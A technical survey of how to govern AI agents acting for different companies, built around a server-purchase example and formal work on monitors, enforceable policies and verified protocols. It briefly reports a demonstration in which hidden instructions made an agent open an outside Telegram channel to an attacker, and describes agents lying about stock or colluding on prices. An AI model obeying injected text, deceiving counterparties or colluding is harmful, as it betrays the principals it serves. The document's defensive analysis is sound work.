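# Governing interactions between AI agents that act for different principals: prevention, message checks and consequences

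## Agents, principals and the three layers of governance

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal in several steps on someone's behalf. Most current agents run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts through its tools and observes the outcome. A program that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, such as sending an offer or placing an order, and can pause the loop until a human approves.

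A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and answers to. When one company runs all the agents in a system, it can rewrite their instructions, read their logs and switch them off. But companies have begun to send agents to deal with customers, suppliers and competitors, who may send agents of their own. No single party controls everything that happens in these dealings, so governing them requires technical limits that each side sets in advance, checks during the exchange, and remedies afterwards.

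### A purchase with three parties

Suppose a company needs server hardware. It gives a purchasing agent a specification, a delivery date and authority to spend up to $20,000, and sends it to an online marketplace. A supplier runs a sales agent there, with a price list and some authority to offer discounts. A third company operates the marketplace. Reid and colleagues describe a similar purchase, in which the buyer lowers the spending limit halfway through the negotiation.

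The buyer wants servers that meet the specification, on time and at a low price. It also wants to hide the most it would pay, since a seller who knows that figure has little reason to go far below it. The supplier wants a good margin and prompt payment. It keeps secret the lowest price it would accept and how much stock it needs to clear. The operator earns a fee on each sale. It benefits from honest dealing because it wants both sides to come back, but it also collects the fee on a sale that the buyer later regrets. All three gain if the right servers arrive and the buyer pays for them. Their interests conflict over the price and over who bears the loss if something goes wrong.

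Each company has its own trust domain, meaning the agents and systems that it controls and sets rules for. A message is what passes from one trust domain to another, such as a request for a quote, a quote, an order or an acceptance. A protocol is an agreed set of rules that specify which messages an agent may send, with what content and under what conditions. For instance, the marketplace's protocol might require an order to refer to a quote that is still open.

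About half of this example already exists. According to Reid and colleagues, agents from Pactum negotiate with suppliers on behalf of the retailer Walmart, within parameters that Walmart sets. As of August 2026, humans still negotiated for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues treat the version with agents on both sides as a near-term extension of a working system.

### What changes when principals differ

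Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, call a session multi-principal if at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and no principal has authority over another's agent. They name three ways in which such a session differs from a system with one principal.

When agents act for different principals, nobody can settle a conflict between them by command. If two agents inside the buyer's company disagree about the specification, a manager decides. If the purchasing agent and the sales agent disagree about whether the price included installation, no manager has authority over both. The two companies have to agree, or fall back on an arbitration rule or an arbiter that they accepted beforehand. The marketplace operator has only the power that its terms of use give it. It can suspend an account or withhold a payment that passes through its systems, but it cannot instruct the supplier's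 agent to offer a better price.

Agents also have less reason to trust each other across trust domains. Within one domain, an agent can usually assume that the others follow the same policies and have no reason to misreport. The purchasing agent cannot assume this about the sales agent, which may be faulty, serve opposing interests or be under an attacker's control. Reid and colleagues add that the buyer cannot inspect the other agent's design, configuration or current state, and so cannot properly test the two agents together before using them.

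Finally, each organisation keeps its own records. The buyer's log records what its agent received and did, and the supplier's log does the same for the supplier's agent. To work out who promised installation, somebody has to combine the two logs and trust that neither company has altered its own. Delay makes this worse, because once one side has acted on a commitment, the other cannot undo it alone. The supplier may have shipped the servers within minutes of the order, while people and lawyers take much longer to settle a contractual dispute.

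Agents within one company can act for different principals. Qian and colleagues give the example of two engineers on one team whose coding agents edit the same files, where neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. This is a milder form of the problem than the purchase, because the engineers' employer could step in.

### Prevention, runtime detection and post-hoc consequences

The three layers of governance differ by when they act. Prevention means design choices, made before the agents interact, that make a class of failure impossible or less likely. For example, suppose the sales agent sends a link and proposes to finish the negotiation there, outside the marketplace. If the buyer's engineers have let the purchasing agent connect only to the marketplace, it cannot open the link, however persuasive the proposal. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration of this danger by the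 security company Zenity Labs. Hidden instructions in text that an agent read made it open a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker over Telegram.

Runtime detection means checks during the interaction, in time to block, delay or escalate. A monitor is software that observes messages or actions and checks whether they comply with the rules. For example, the purchasing agent might send its order twice because the first confirmation came late. A monitor can compare the second order with the state of the deal, find that the first order already used up the quote, and refuse the second before the supplier ships another set of servers.

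Post-hoc consequences are the investigation, sanction, reversal, compensation or liability that can follow an interaction. Suppose the servers arrive with half the memory the sales agent promised. The quote looked right when the purchasing agent accepted it, and nobody on the buyer's side could inspect the servers. The buyer now needs attribution, which establishes which agent made the promise and which principal answers for it. The supplier then owes a refund or replacement, and the marketplace may also sanction the supplier by imposing a penalty for breaking its rules.

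### Invalid messages and valid but harmful ones

A message is invalid if the protocol or the sender's authority does not permit it at that point. The duplicate order is invalid because no open quote remains, although the same text was valid a minute earlier. A correctly formatted order for $25,000 is also invalid, because the buyer authorised only $20,000. The marketplace cannot enforce that limit unless the buyer discloses it, and the buyer has good reason to keep it from the seller. The check therefore probably has to run in the buyer's own trust domain or under a strict promise of confidentiality.

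A valid but harmful message passes every formal check and still deceives, manipulates, leaks data or serves a forbidden plan. For example, the sales agent writes that another buyer is about to take the last ten units. The format is correct and the agent is allowed to write at this point, but the claim is false. To detect this, a monitor would need the supplier's stock figures, which are not in the message. Other harms are visible only across many messages, as when several suppliers' agents raise their prices together and each price is a permitted offer on its own.

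*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why better formats do not close this gap. It surveys 18 protocols for agent communication and separates three tasks: delivering a message reliably, giving it a structure that both sides can parse, and making sure that both sides mean the same thing by it. Most of the protocols handle delivery and structure well but offer little for clarifying or verifying meaning, so even honest agents can misunderstand each other. For example, a field for the delivery date may hold 1 March, which the supplier reads as the day the servers leave the warehouse and the buyer as the day they arrive. The buyer's new office then opens without servers, although nobody has lied and no rule has failed. An agreed vocabulary would prevent this misunderstanding, but not the lie about a rival buyer.

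### Three tiers, and who can act in each

How much of this any one company can do depends on what the agents' principals have in common. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Common governance | Basis of trust | Who can act | A version of the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Known origin of each agent | That organisation, across the whole system | The purchasing agent asks the company's own budget agent for approval |
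| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules and infrastructure | The shared framework vouches for participants | Each organisation for its own agents; the framework for what passes between them | The purchasing agent and the sales agent meet on the marketplace |
| Open environments | No central authority; voluntary standards at most | Verification, or no trust at all | Each organisation for its own agents; collective action for the rest | The purchasing agent finds an unknown seller on the open web |

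The running example belongs to the federated tier. The framework in this tier consists of an agreement and infrastructure. The agreement covers matters such as standards of conduct, dispute resolution and liability. The infrastructure includes message formats, identity systems, shared logs and monitoring of the whole population of agents. Participants can write the framework together, as partners in a joint venture might, or a mediating party can set it. On a marketplace, the operator sets it, and a buyer who dislikes the terms usually has little choice but to leave.

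In an open environment, a company cannot appeal to a framework. Reid and colleagues advise it to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. The company can then limit what its agent is able to do, which makes the agent less useful, or join others in building voluntary standards and public infrastructure.

An organisation enters a tier through its deployment decisions, regardless of how technically sophisticated its agents are. It can also enter one without noticing. A purchasing agent that follows the supplier's link out of the marketplace moves from the federated tier to the open one in the middle of a negotiation. A business that built a service agent for human customers has to deal with someone else's agent as soon as a customer sends one.

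The tiers are an analytical framework that draws on published research and consultations with industry. They help identify who could apply a given control, but they don't show how well it works. Reid and colleagues also say that their lists of controls are selective and that they are not recommending any particular control.

They divide those controls into four classes. Prevention controls interrupt the path from a risky condition to a failure. Recovery controls detect a failure once it is under way and limit the damage. Foundational controls supply what the others need, such as identity and logging, and assurance activities test whether the other controls work.

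These classes only partly match the three layers, because Reid and colleagues sort controls by their position relative to a failure, while the layers sort them by time relative to an interaction. They count a filter that stops the purchasing agent from sending confidential data as prevention, since no leak has happened yet. Here, both that filter and human approval before an irreversible order belong to runtime detection, because they operate while the agents interact. Their recovery class covers two layers, since an automatic halt to trading is runtime detection and a dispute procedure is a post-hoc consequence. They also list shared incident reports under prevention, which makes sense if the reports are meant to help one company avoid repeating another's bad purchase. Foundational controls support all three layers, but post-hoc consequences depend on them most, since attribution without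 identity or records is guesswork. Assurance has no layer of its own because it tests whether the layers work, for example by running the two agents together in a sandbox.

### How agents connect across organisations today

Agents make these connections mainly through two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic started, links an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, links one agent to another. The purchasing agent could use MCP to look up the company's inventory and A2A to ask the supplier's agent for a quote.

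*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps of an A2A exchange. The supplier publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file that lists what its agent can do, where to reach it and how a client must authenticate. The purchasing agent fetches the card, authenticates and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The sales agent replies directly or opens a task with its own identifier. The task then moves through defined states, including a paused state for when the sales agent needs more input, such as a delivery address. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The sales agent returns the result, here a quote, as a document or data file. Throughout the exchange, the buyer sees only what the sales agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools.

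This gives the marketplace a common format and some order in the conversation, but little other governance. A completed task may still contain a false quote. Qian and colleagues argue that MCP and A2A both assume a single principal who owns and trusts every agent, which seems too strong for A2A. Opaque agents that authenticate each other are a reasonable design for strangers, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents A2A as a way to communicate across organisational boundaries. Qian and colleagues also propose a rival layer, their own multi-principal protocol MPAC. They are more convincing on the narrower point that A2A has no procedure for two principals of equal standing to resolve a disagreement.

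The Agentic AI Foundation now looks after the specifications of both standards, MCP and A2A. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched it in December 2025 with MCP among its first projects. A2A moved there from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio on 17 August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. By late October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations. It cannot suspend a dishonest sales agent or order a refund, because A2A has no central operator. If anyone has those powers, it is whoever runs the marketplace.

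Figures on adoption come largely from parties with an interest in it. The Linux Foundation announced in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from more than 50 a year earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) repeated the number in August and claimed production use in supply chains and financial services. However, an organisation can support a standard without running agents on it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, which makes it easy to adopt but does not show how many customers use it. For MCP, The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins* reports more than 110 million downloads a month, which indicates heavy interest among developers but is weak evidence of dealings between companies.

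Practitioners report more modest use. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, a partner at the consultancy Emerton Data describes clients who still build agents for single tasks. The firm itself uses MCP heavily but has so far used A2A less. In mid-2026, marketplaces, insurers and financial firms told Reid and colleagues that organisations had several agents but rarely connected them deliberately.

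The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* is a detailed report on an assistant that uses A2A inside a single company, the data platform Eon. Eon's engineers would choose A2A again, but they found that it did not carry the identity of the person who asked a question, or enough about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it. Colleagues at Eon can fill these gaps by asking one another, but a buyer and a supplier in dispute over missing memory would have to rely on whatever each had chosen to log.

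## Which rules can be enforced before, during and after an interaction

Research on rules for software agents distinguishes two ways of upholding a rule. Regimentation makes violations impossible, while enforcement responds to them, usually with a penalty. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) illustrates the difference with train tickets. A station barrier that opens only for ticket holders regiments the rule that passengers must buy a ticket. A fine for travelling without one enforces the rule, and a guard can remove a passenger who refuses to pay the fine from the train.

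On the marketplace, payment software that rejects any transfer without an accepted quote works like the barrier, and suspending suppliers who deliver late works like the fine. Regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, mostly belongs to prevention, but it can also happen at runtime, as when a monitor blocks a $25,000 order as the agent sends it. Computer security researchers use "enforcement" in a sense closer to regimentation, since they call a policy enforceable if a mechanism can stop every violation.

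### Regimentation and its critics

If regimentation stops the buyer's agent from paying without an accepted quote, nobody has to trace a premature payment, prove who was at fault or recover the money from a supplier in another country. Regimentation also works on agents that do not respond to penalties.

King raises two objections. First, a designer may have no hard constraint available. For example, the marketplace can't build anything that makes a lorry arrive. Second, a rule that is right in general can be wrong in an emergency, when a driver may have good reason to break the speed limit. Suppose the marketplace prevents anyone from changing a delivery address after an order is placed, because thieves use such changes to divert goods. If the buyer's warehouse floods the next day, the servers it ordered will still be sent there.

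The marketplace could write an exception into the rule, but only if its engineers foresaw the case and the software can recognise it. A penalty can also account for unforeseen cases, because someone can ask afterwards whether the violation was justified. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming language that supports this kind of check. In one example, an agent named Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If it misses the deadline, a separate sanction rule imposes a fine unless Alice is in an emergency. The exception is still written in code here, but a person with time to look at the evidence could make the same decision.

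Regimentation also locks in mistakes. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, imagine a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a €10,000 fine. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it, but a car that keeps to the limit needs 40. If the designer had regimented the limit, every car would miss the target. With a fine, the designer can cut the penalty to €5 and let drivers break the bad rule, although it seems more natural to raise the limit, as Dell'Anna and colleagues also suggest. However, a fine only discourages violations, and somebody bears the harm of those that still happen.

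It may also be unclear who could impose the constraint. Yan and colleagues argue that a central authority becomes impractical in large distributed systems, and they describe alternatives in which some agents police others or each agent applies the rules to itself. In the purchase, no party controls both agents, so no one can regiment the whole interaction.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, treats the choice between regimentation and enforcement as a decision about a system's architecture. Software can check a building's design against regulations once, before construction, but agents that make decisions every day need continuous checks on their behaviour.

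### Safety and liveness

Continuous checks can only catch a violation that shows up at a definite point in the record of events. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives definitions that computer scientists still use to identify such violations. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the system stops. A property is the set of runs that satisfy some rule.

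A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. A run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the breach. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β. For example, the rule that the buyer pays nothing before accepting a quote is a safety property. Once the log contains a payment with no earlier acceptance, the buyer has broken the rule, even if a refund follows.

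A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite record α has at least one continuation β such that αβ is in P. "The supplier eventually delivers the servers" is an example. Even after a year without delivery, the servers could still arrive, so no finite record can prove a breach.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a contract might require the supplier to ship the servers, but not before the buyer has paid. The safety part is that no shipment precedes payment, and the liveness part is that a shipment eventually happens. The proof starts from the smallest safety property that contains the rule. Runs that satisfy this safety property but still break the rule do so only because something the rule requires never happens, and a liveness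 property excludes exactly those runs.

A promise to deliver "eventually" is a liveness property, but real contracts usually set a date, which turns it into a safety property. If the servers have not arrived by the end of 1 March, the record shows the breach. This helps the buyer prove its case, but it doesn't mean that anyone could have prevented the breach.

### Monitors that can only halt a run

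*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping it. Firewalls and operating-system access checks work roughly like this. Such a monitor must judge each run on its own. It cannot know what would come next, so it must stop a run that is about to break the policy even if later steps would have put things right. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that, because of these limits, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

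He describes these monitors as automata, simple machines with a set of states and a list of permitted steps for each state. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits sending. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a state that does not permit sending, and any attempt to send then halts the program. A monitor for the purchase could start in a state that does not permit payment and move to one that does when the buyer accepts a quote.

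In another of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, the automaton permits the provider only to serve the customer once that customer has paid. But the provider can still do nothing. The stronger rule, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property, so the monitor cannot enforce it. Similarly, the marketplace could bar a supplier from taking new orders until it ships the one the buyer has paid for. This puts pressure on a supplier who wants to keep trading, but does little against one who planned to disappear with the money.

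Even some safety properties are unenforceable. Schneider points out that a monitor can stop a program but not time, so it cannot guarantee a response within a fixed number of seconds. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it can count ticks and refuse logins until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units. After the third tick without a delivery, the system still complies, so the monitor has no ground to stop it. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot refuse a tick. By the same reasoning, the marketplace can enforce a waiting period between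 two large orders but not a delivery date.

### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

Halting is a crude response. If the purchasing agent sends the same order twice, the buyer would rather drop the duplicate than end the negotiation. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can suppress an action, insert one, or do both. They call monitors that can do both edit automata.

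A monitor must be both sound and transparent. It is sound if everything outsiders can observe complies with the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already complied. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could satisfy nearly any rule by blocking everything, which would be useless to a company that wants servers.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the same three researchers proved that edit automata can enforce more than safety properties. The monitor signals that an action has been accepted but holds it until the whole sequence complies. For example, the buyer's company may require every server order to come with an order for a support contract. If its agent places the server order first, it temporarily breaks the rule, and a monitor that can only halt would have to stop it there. An edit automaton holds the server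 order until the support order arrives and then sends both.

This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings comply, that is, when it keeps returning to compliance. All safety properties and some liveness properties qualify.

The rule that the supplier must eventually deliver every order does not qualify if orders overlap. Suppose a second order comes in before the supplier has delivered the first, a third before it has delivered the second, and so on. The supplier may eventually deliver every order, but after the first one comes in, the record always contains an open order. A monitor that released only compliant sequences, without rearranging the events in them, would therefore hold everything back forever.

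There are also practical limits on which actions a monitor can hold back or insert. It cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. If the support order needs the supplier's confirmation of the server order, holding back the server order blocks both. A quote may also expire while the monitor holds the acceptance. A monitor cannot insert a signed payment without the buyer's secret key, and it cannot insert a physical action such as delivering servers to a warehouse.

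### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose a buyer wants to keep its $20,000 limit secret from a supplier, and its agent offers $18,500. Nobody can tell from the log of this negotiation alone whether the offer revealed anything about the limit. The supplier has learned little if the agent would have offered the same amount with a $30,000 limit. But if the agent always offers 92.5% of its limit, a supplier who knows this can calculate the limit exactly.

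Whether information leaks depends on what would have happened in other possible runs. Schneider uses this to show that a ban on information flow is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because nobody can decide compliance by looking at each run separately. Such rules are now usually called hyperproperties. Being able to edit a run does not help, because an edit automaton also has only one run to work with.

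A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the buyer wants. For example, the ban on sending messages after reading a file prevents a program from leaking the file in a later message, but it also blocks harmless messages. The buyer could split its agent in two, so that one part negotiates without ever reading the limit and the other only approves or rejects the final price. But the supplier would still learn something about the limit from a rejection.

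Before deployment, the buyer can also run the same negotiation many times with different limits and compare the offers. These tests can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out, because they cover only some of the possible negotiations.

### The limits of a partial view

The formal results assume that a monitor receives every relevant event. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of sending covers every way to send one, including those deep in the system. A rule that checks only calls to the payment function has the same weakness, because if the purchasing agent types the company's card number into a chat message, the supplier can charge the card without such a call.

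Much of the relevant information is hidden across trust domains by design. The operator can see the messages and payments that pass through its platform for every seller, but it normally can't see the buyer's spending limit or the supplier's stock figures.

Schneider notes that separate monitors can each enforce one rule and together enforce them all. A component can enforce a rule alone if all the events that matter for that rule occur within it. The buyer's spending limit is one such rule. This arrangement fails for a rule requiring honest statements about stock, because the component with the relevant facts belongs to the seller, who would gain from a lie.

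*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) shows how a monitor can infer some of the actions it does not observe. In the paper's example, three robots move between offices, and no robot may enter an occupied one. Cameras cover only some corridors. Two robots enter an occupied office along corridors without cameras, so the monitor records neither move. A camera then records one of them leaving that office. Because the monitor knows where this robot started, it can infer that the robot entered the office and broke the rule.

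Criado and Such found in simulations that this kind of reconstruction noticeably increased the number of violations detected. They distinguish cases in which the monitor can identify the action that broke a rule from those in which it can establish only that an agent broke one. The second kind of finding may justify an investigation but is a weak basis for a penalty.

Other researchers have proposed adding monitors, or writing rules that fit what the existing monitors can observe. Criado and Such reply, correctly, that an online market cannot rewrite trading law to suit its monitors. However, it can add its own rules that are easier to check, such as requiring sellers to keep all negotiation on the platform. A single message with an outside link is enough to show a breach of that rule.

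### Four rules of the purchase

The table applies these limits to four rules that the marketplace might adopt.

| Rule | Formal type | What someone must observe | Earliest layer that can act | What is left for later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment before an accepted quote | Safety | The acceptance and the payment request, before money moves | Prevention: the payment function requires an accepted quote | Payments by another route; acceptances without authority |
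| Delivery by a deadline | Safety, but nobody can stop the clock | The agreed date, the time and the arrival of the servers | Prevention can make lateness less likely but cannot exclude it | Warnings at runtime; refund or compensation after a breach |
| An honest statement of stock | Safety, if the record includes the true stock | The statement and the stock at that moment | Prevention, if the figure comes directly from the supplier's inventory system | False inventory records; false claims in free text |
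| No price-fixing among sellers | Safety for a ban on certain messages; a comparison of runs for a ban on coordinated pricing | Contacts between sellers, and how each would price if the others priced differently | Prevention: no private channel between sellers on the marketplace | Contacts elsewhere; coordination without messages |

The payment rule is the easiest to enforce because both events can pass through the operator's systems. Protocol languages can express this kind of ordering directly. If the buyer pays by bank transfer instead, the operator can't see the payment, so the check has to run in the buyer's own systems.

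The marketplace can reject quotes from suppliers who have no stock, and a monitor can alert the buyer if nothing has shipped two days before the deadline, but these checks cannot guarantee that the servers arrive on time. The parties also need to agree whose record of the delivery they will accept. The buyer has less reason to trust a scan by the supplier's courier than a receipt signed by its own warehouse.

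A live inventory feed stops the sales agent from inventing a number in the stock field, but the agent can still claim in the chat that another buyer is about to take the last ten units. The operator may be able to catch this later by the kind of inference that Criado and Such describe. If the supplier sells fifty more units that afternoon without a new shipment, the claim was false, but by then the buyer has probably paid too much.

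Price-fixing is harder to prove because the same record can fit guilt and innocence. Suppose two suppliers raise their price from $18,000 to $19,000 on the same morning. They may have agreed to do so, or memory chips may have become more expensive for both. The operator would log the same two offers in either case. Statistical methods can help an investigator identify suspicious pricing, but proving collusion requires evidence of contact or a way to find out what each supplier would have charged if the other had not raised its price. With software agents, an investigator could in principle rerun the pricing under different conditions, provided the suppliers kept the version of the agent that set the price and would hand it over.

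## Protocols that rule out whole classes of failure

The marketplace can have a monitor block any payment sent before a quote is accepted. It can also build this rule into its protocol, so that the purchasing agent's software has no valid way to send an early payment. If the protocol is written in a formal language, its designers can also search it for faults before anyone builds an agent.

### Messages that depend on information

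The Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), which Munindar Singh introduced in 2011, specifies what an agent must know to send a message, whereas most protocol languages specify the order in which agents send their messages. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) uses BSPL to describe a purchase with two roles, buyer and seller, and four messages. Each message has a schema that lists its sender, receiver and terms. The sender must already know the terms marked "in" and sets the terms marked "out" for the first time.

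| Message | Sender | Terms the sender must know | Terms the message sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for quote | Buyer | None | ID, item |
| Quote | Seller | ID, item | Price |
| Buy | Buyer | ID, item, price | Done |
| Reject | Buyer | ID, price | Done |

The ID is a key that identifies one purchase, and within that purchase every other term can have only one value. If the buyer requests a 64-core server under ID 10, a quote under ID 10 for a 32-core server is invalid. The same quote under ID 11 would belong to a different purchase.

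These four schemas rule out several failures. The purchasing agent can't place an order before it has a quote, because the order needs a price and only a quote supplies one. It can't both buy and reject, because both messages set "done" and a term can be new only once. Sending the same order twice does no damage, because the second copy has the same ID and adds no information. However, an agent that makes a new request under a new ID can still buy the servers twice.

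A third marking, "nil", means that the sender must not know a term and does not set it. Christie and colleagues use it to let a seller withdraw a quote. The withdrawal sets the term "rescinded", and the buyer can send an order only while it does not know that term. Because this condition covers only the buyer's own knowledge, an order and a withdrawal that cross on the network are both valid, and the marketplace needs another rule to settle whether there was a sale.

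Because the conditions concern information rather than message order, agents can receive messages in any sequence and resend lost ones. Christie and colleagues run their agents over UDP, a basic internet transport that may lose or reorder messages. Using UDP is convenient for companies that share no messaging infrastructure.

Their programming system, Kiko, puts an adapter between an agent's decision logic and the network. The adapter keeps a history of the agent's messages and works out which messages the agent could validly send next. It presents these as forms with the known terms filled in, and the decision logic selects which to send and completes them. In one example, a faulty program completes both the Buy form and the Reject form for the same purchase, and the adapter sends neither.

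Christie and colleagues prove that agents built this way can reach only states that the protocol allows, and that they can produce every run it allows if messages arrive. The decision logic in their examples is ordinary Python code. A language model could fill in the same forms, and it could then make mistakes only in which forms it picks and what values it enters.

### Finding faults before building agents

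A protocol can produce a failure even if every agent follows it. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) gives an example with three messages. The buyer requests an item, and then the buyer may pay and the seller may ship, in either order or at the same time. The payment message sets a term called "paid" and the shipment message sets one called "status". In the faulty version, the shipment message also sets "paid".

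Suppose the purchasing agent pays and sends a message that sets "paid" to "$18,500 by bank transfer". Before this message arrives, the sales agent ships the servers and sets "paid" to "on account, due in 30 days". Both messages are valid because neither agent knew that the other was setting the term, but the two companies now hold contradictory records of one purchase.

The tool Tango finds this fault by exploring the possible runs. In Tango, a protocol is safe if no run can give a term two values, and live if every run can continue to completion. Both definitions are narrower than Alpern and Schneider's. For the faulty protocol, Tango printed the four steps that lead to the conflict: the buyer sends the request, the buyer sends the payment, the seller receives the request, and the seller ships. It also reported that the protocol is not live, because a purchase is incomplete without a "status"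 and no message sets one any more.

Each check took less than two milliseconds. The number of runs can grow exponentially with the size of a protocol, so Tango groups runs that differ only in ways that don't affect the result. The correct version of this small protocol already has 12 complete runs, and Tango needed to examine only one.

The designer of the faulty protocol never decided who sets the term "paid". *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024) presents a language in which the designer ranks the roles that may set each term. In its version of the purchase, the buyer has priority in setting the item and the seller has priority in setting the price, so if both try to set the price at once, the seller's figure counts. The designer can also declare that two actions exclude each other.

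Their unsafe example adds a shipper and doesn't declare that acceptance and rejection exclude each other. The buyer accepts a quote, and the seller instructs the shipper to deliver. The buyer then rejects the quote just as the shipper delivers. The designer had declared rejection and delivery incompatible, but neither the buyer nor the shipper could see the other's action in time. Singh and colleagues' checker detects this fault. On a laptop, its liveness checks took less than a second on average for each of 13 sample protocols, and its safety checks took about as long.

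Their software then translates the protocol into BSPL and adds the coordination that the ranking requires. For instance, the seller cannot choose the item until the buyer has sent a message that passes this right to the seller.

### From a global workflow to local programs

A designer can also start from one description of the whole interaction and derive a separate program for each participant, a step called projection. In multiparty session types, a global type describes who sends what to whom, and projection gives each participant a local type. A compiler can then check each participant's program against its local type. A good reason to restrict programs this way is that no algorithm can decide whether arbitrary untyped programs that exchange messages will ever reach an error, as *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026) proves.

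A compiler cannot check a language model like this, so *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) separates the coordination of agents from what the models do. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. The paper's language builds on these charts and treats model calls, tool calls and human decisions as closed boxes with typed inputs and outputs. Every branch and loop has one owner, the participant that decides which way to go.

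A workflow for the server purchase might begin with a quote from the sales agent. If the purchasing agent accepts the quote, the sales agent asks a courier's agent to deliver, and the courier's agent confirms the delivery to the buyer. If the purchasing agent declines, the sales agent releases the stock.

Projection goes through this workflow once for each participant and keeps only the steps that concern that participant. The purchasing agent's program contains the decision. The sales agent and the courier's agent also need the outcome, so projection adds a control message from the purchasing agent to each of them. Both wait for this message before choosing a branch.

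Without control messages, an agent may handle its messages in the wrong order. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and to an executor, who work in parallel. An orchestrator then combines the reviewer's critique with the executor's result. If it takes whichever message arrives first, it may process the result before the critique, and then the run cannot finish as specified. The planner prevents this by sending the orchestrator a control message to expect the critique first.

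Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting programs are free of deadlock, a state in which participants wait for one another and none can proceed. Formally, every partial run of the local programs can be extended to a complete run. They also prove that the complete runs match those of the global workflow, apart from the control messages. They checked the proofs with Lean, software that verifies each step.

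The proof requires a well-typed workflow, so that a step that needs a price does not receive a date. It also requires that each channel deliver messages in the order they were sent and that every loop end. The result shows only that a run can continue, so a badly designed scheduler could still leave one agent without a turn.

A model call that never returns would keep the other agents waiting, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. The guarantee also does not cover what the models produce, as one of their tests illustrates. They asked language models to write workflows that split the calculation of (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x) among three calculator agents. The whole result was to be 0 if the denominator was zero.

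The system accepted all ten of GPT-4.1's workflows on the first attempt, and all ten ran to completion, but only six gave the right answer. The other four returned −10 when x was 3, because they set only the fraction to zero. GPT-4o mini and two small open models produced no acceptable workflow within eight attempts. All of these models are old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the proof covers the same properties whichever model writes the workflow.

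### Repairing a draft with counterexamples

Typing a workflow correctly is easier than foreseeing every order in which independent agents might act. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft the protocol, then looks for faults with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach.

The language model first reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the resources they share, and the channels between them, with the messages each channel may carry. Xia and colleagues call this list the topology. The model then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary program code, and software translates them into TLA+, a formal language for concurrent systems.

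The model checker, TLC, then tries every order in which the agents could act and every choice they could make. To keep the search finite, Xia and colleagues limit each channel to three waiting messages by default. If TLC finds a fault, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to it. The language model revises the agents' steps to remove the fault, and TLC searches again.

In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. The first draft of the protocol lets the data analyst stop once it has supplied figures to every researcher. But if the reviewer then sends a section back for revision, the researcher waits for new figures from an analyst that has stopped, the reviewer waits for the researcher, and the editor waits for the reviewer. TLC found this deadlock in a sequence of 97 steps.

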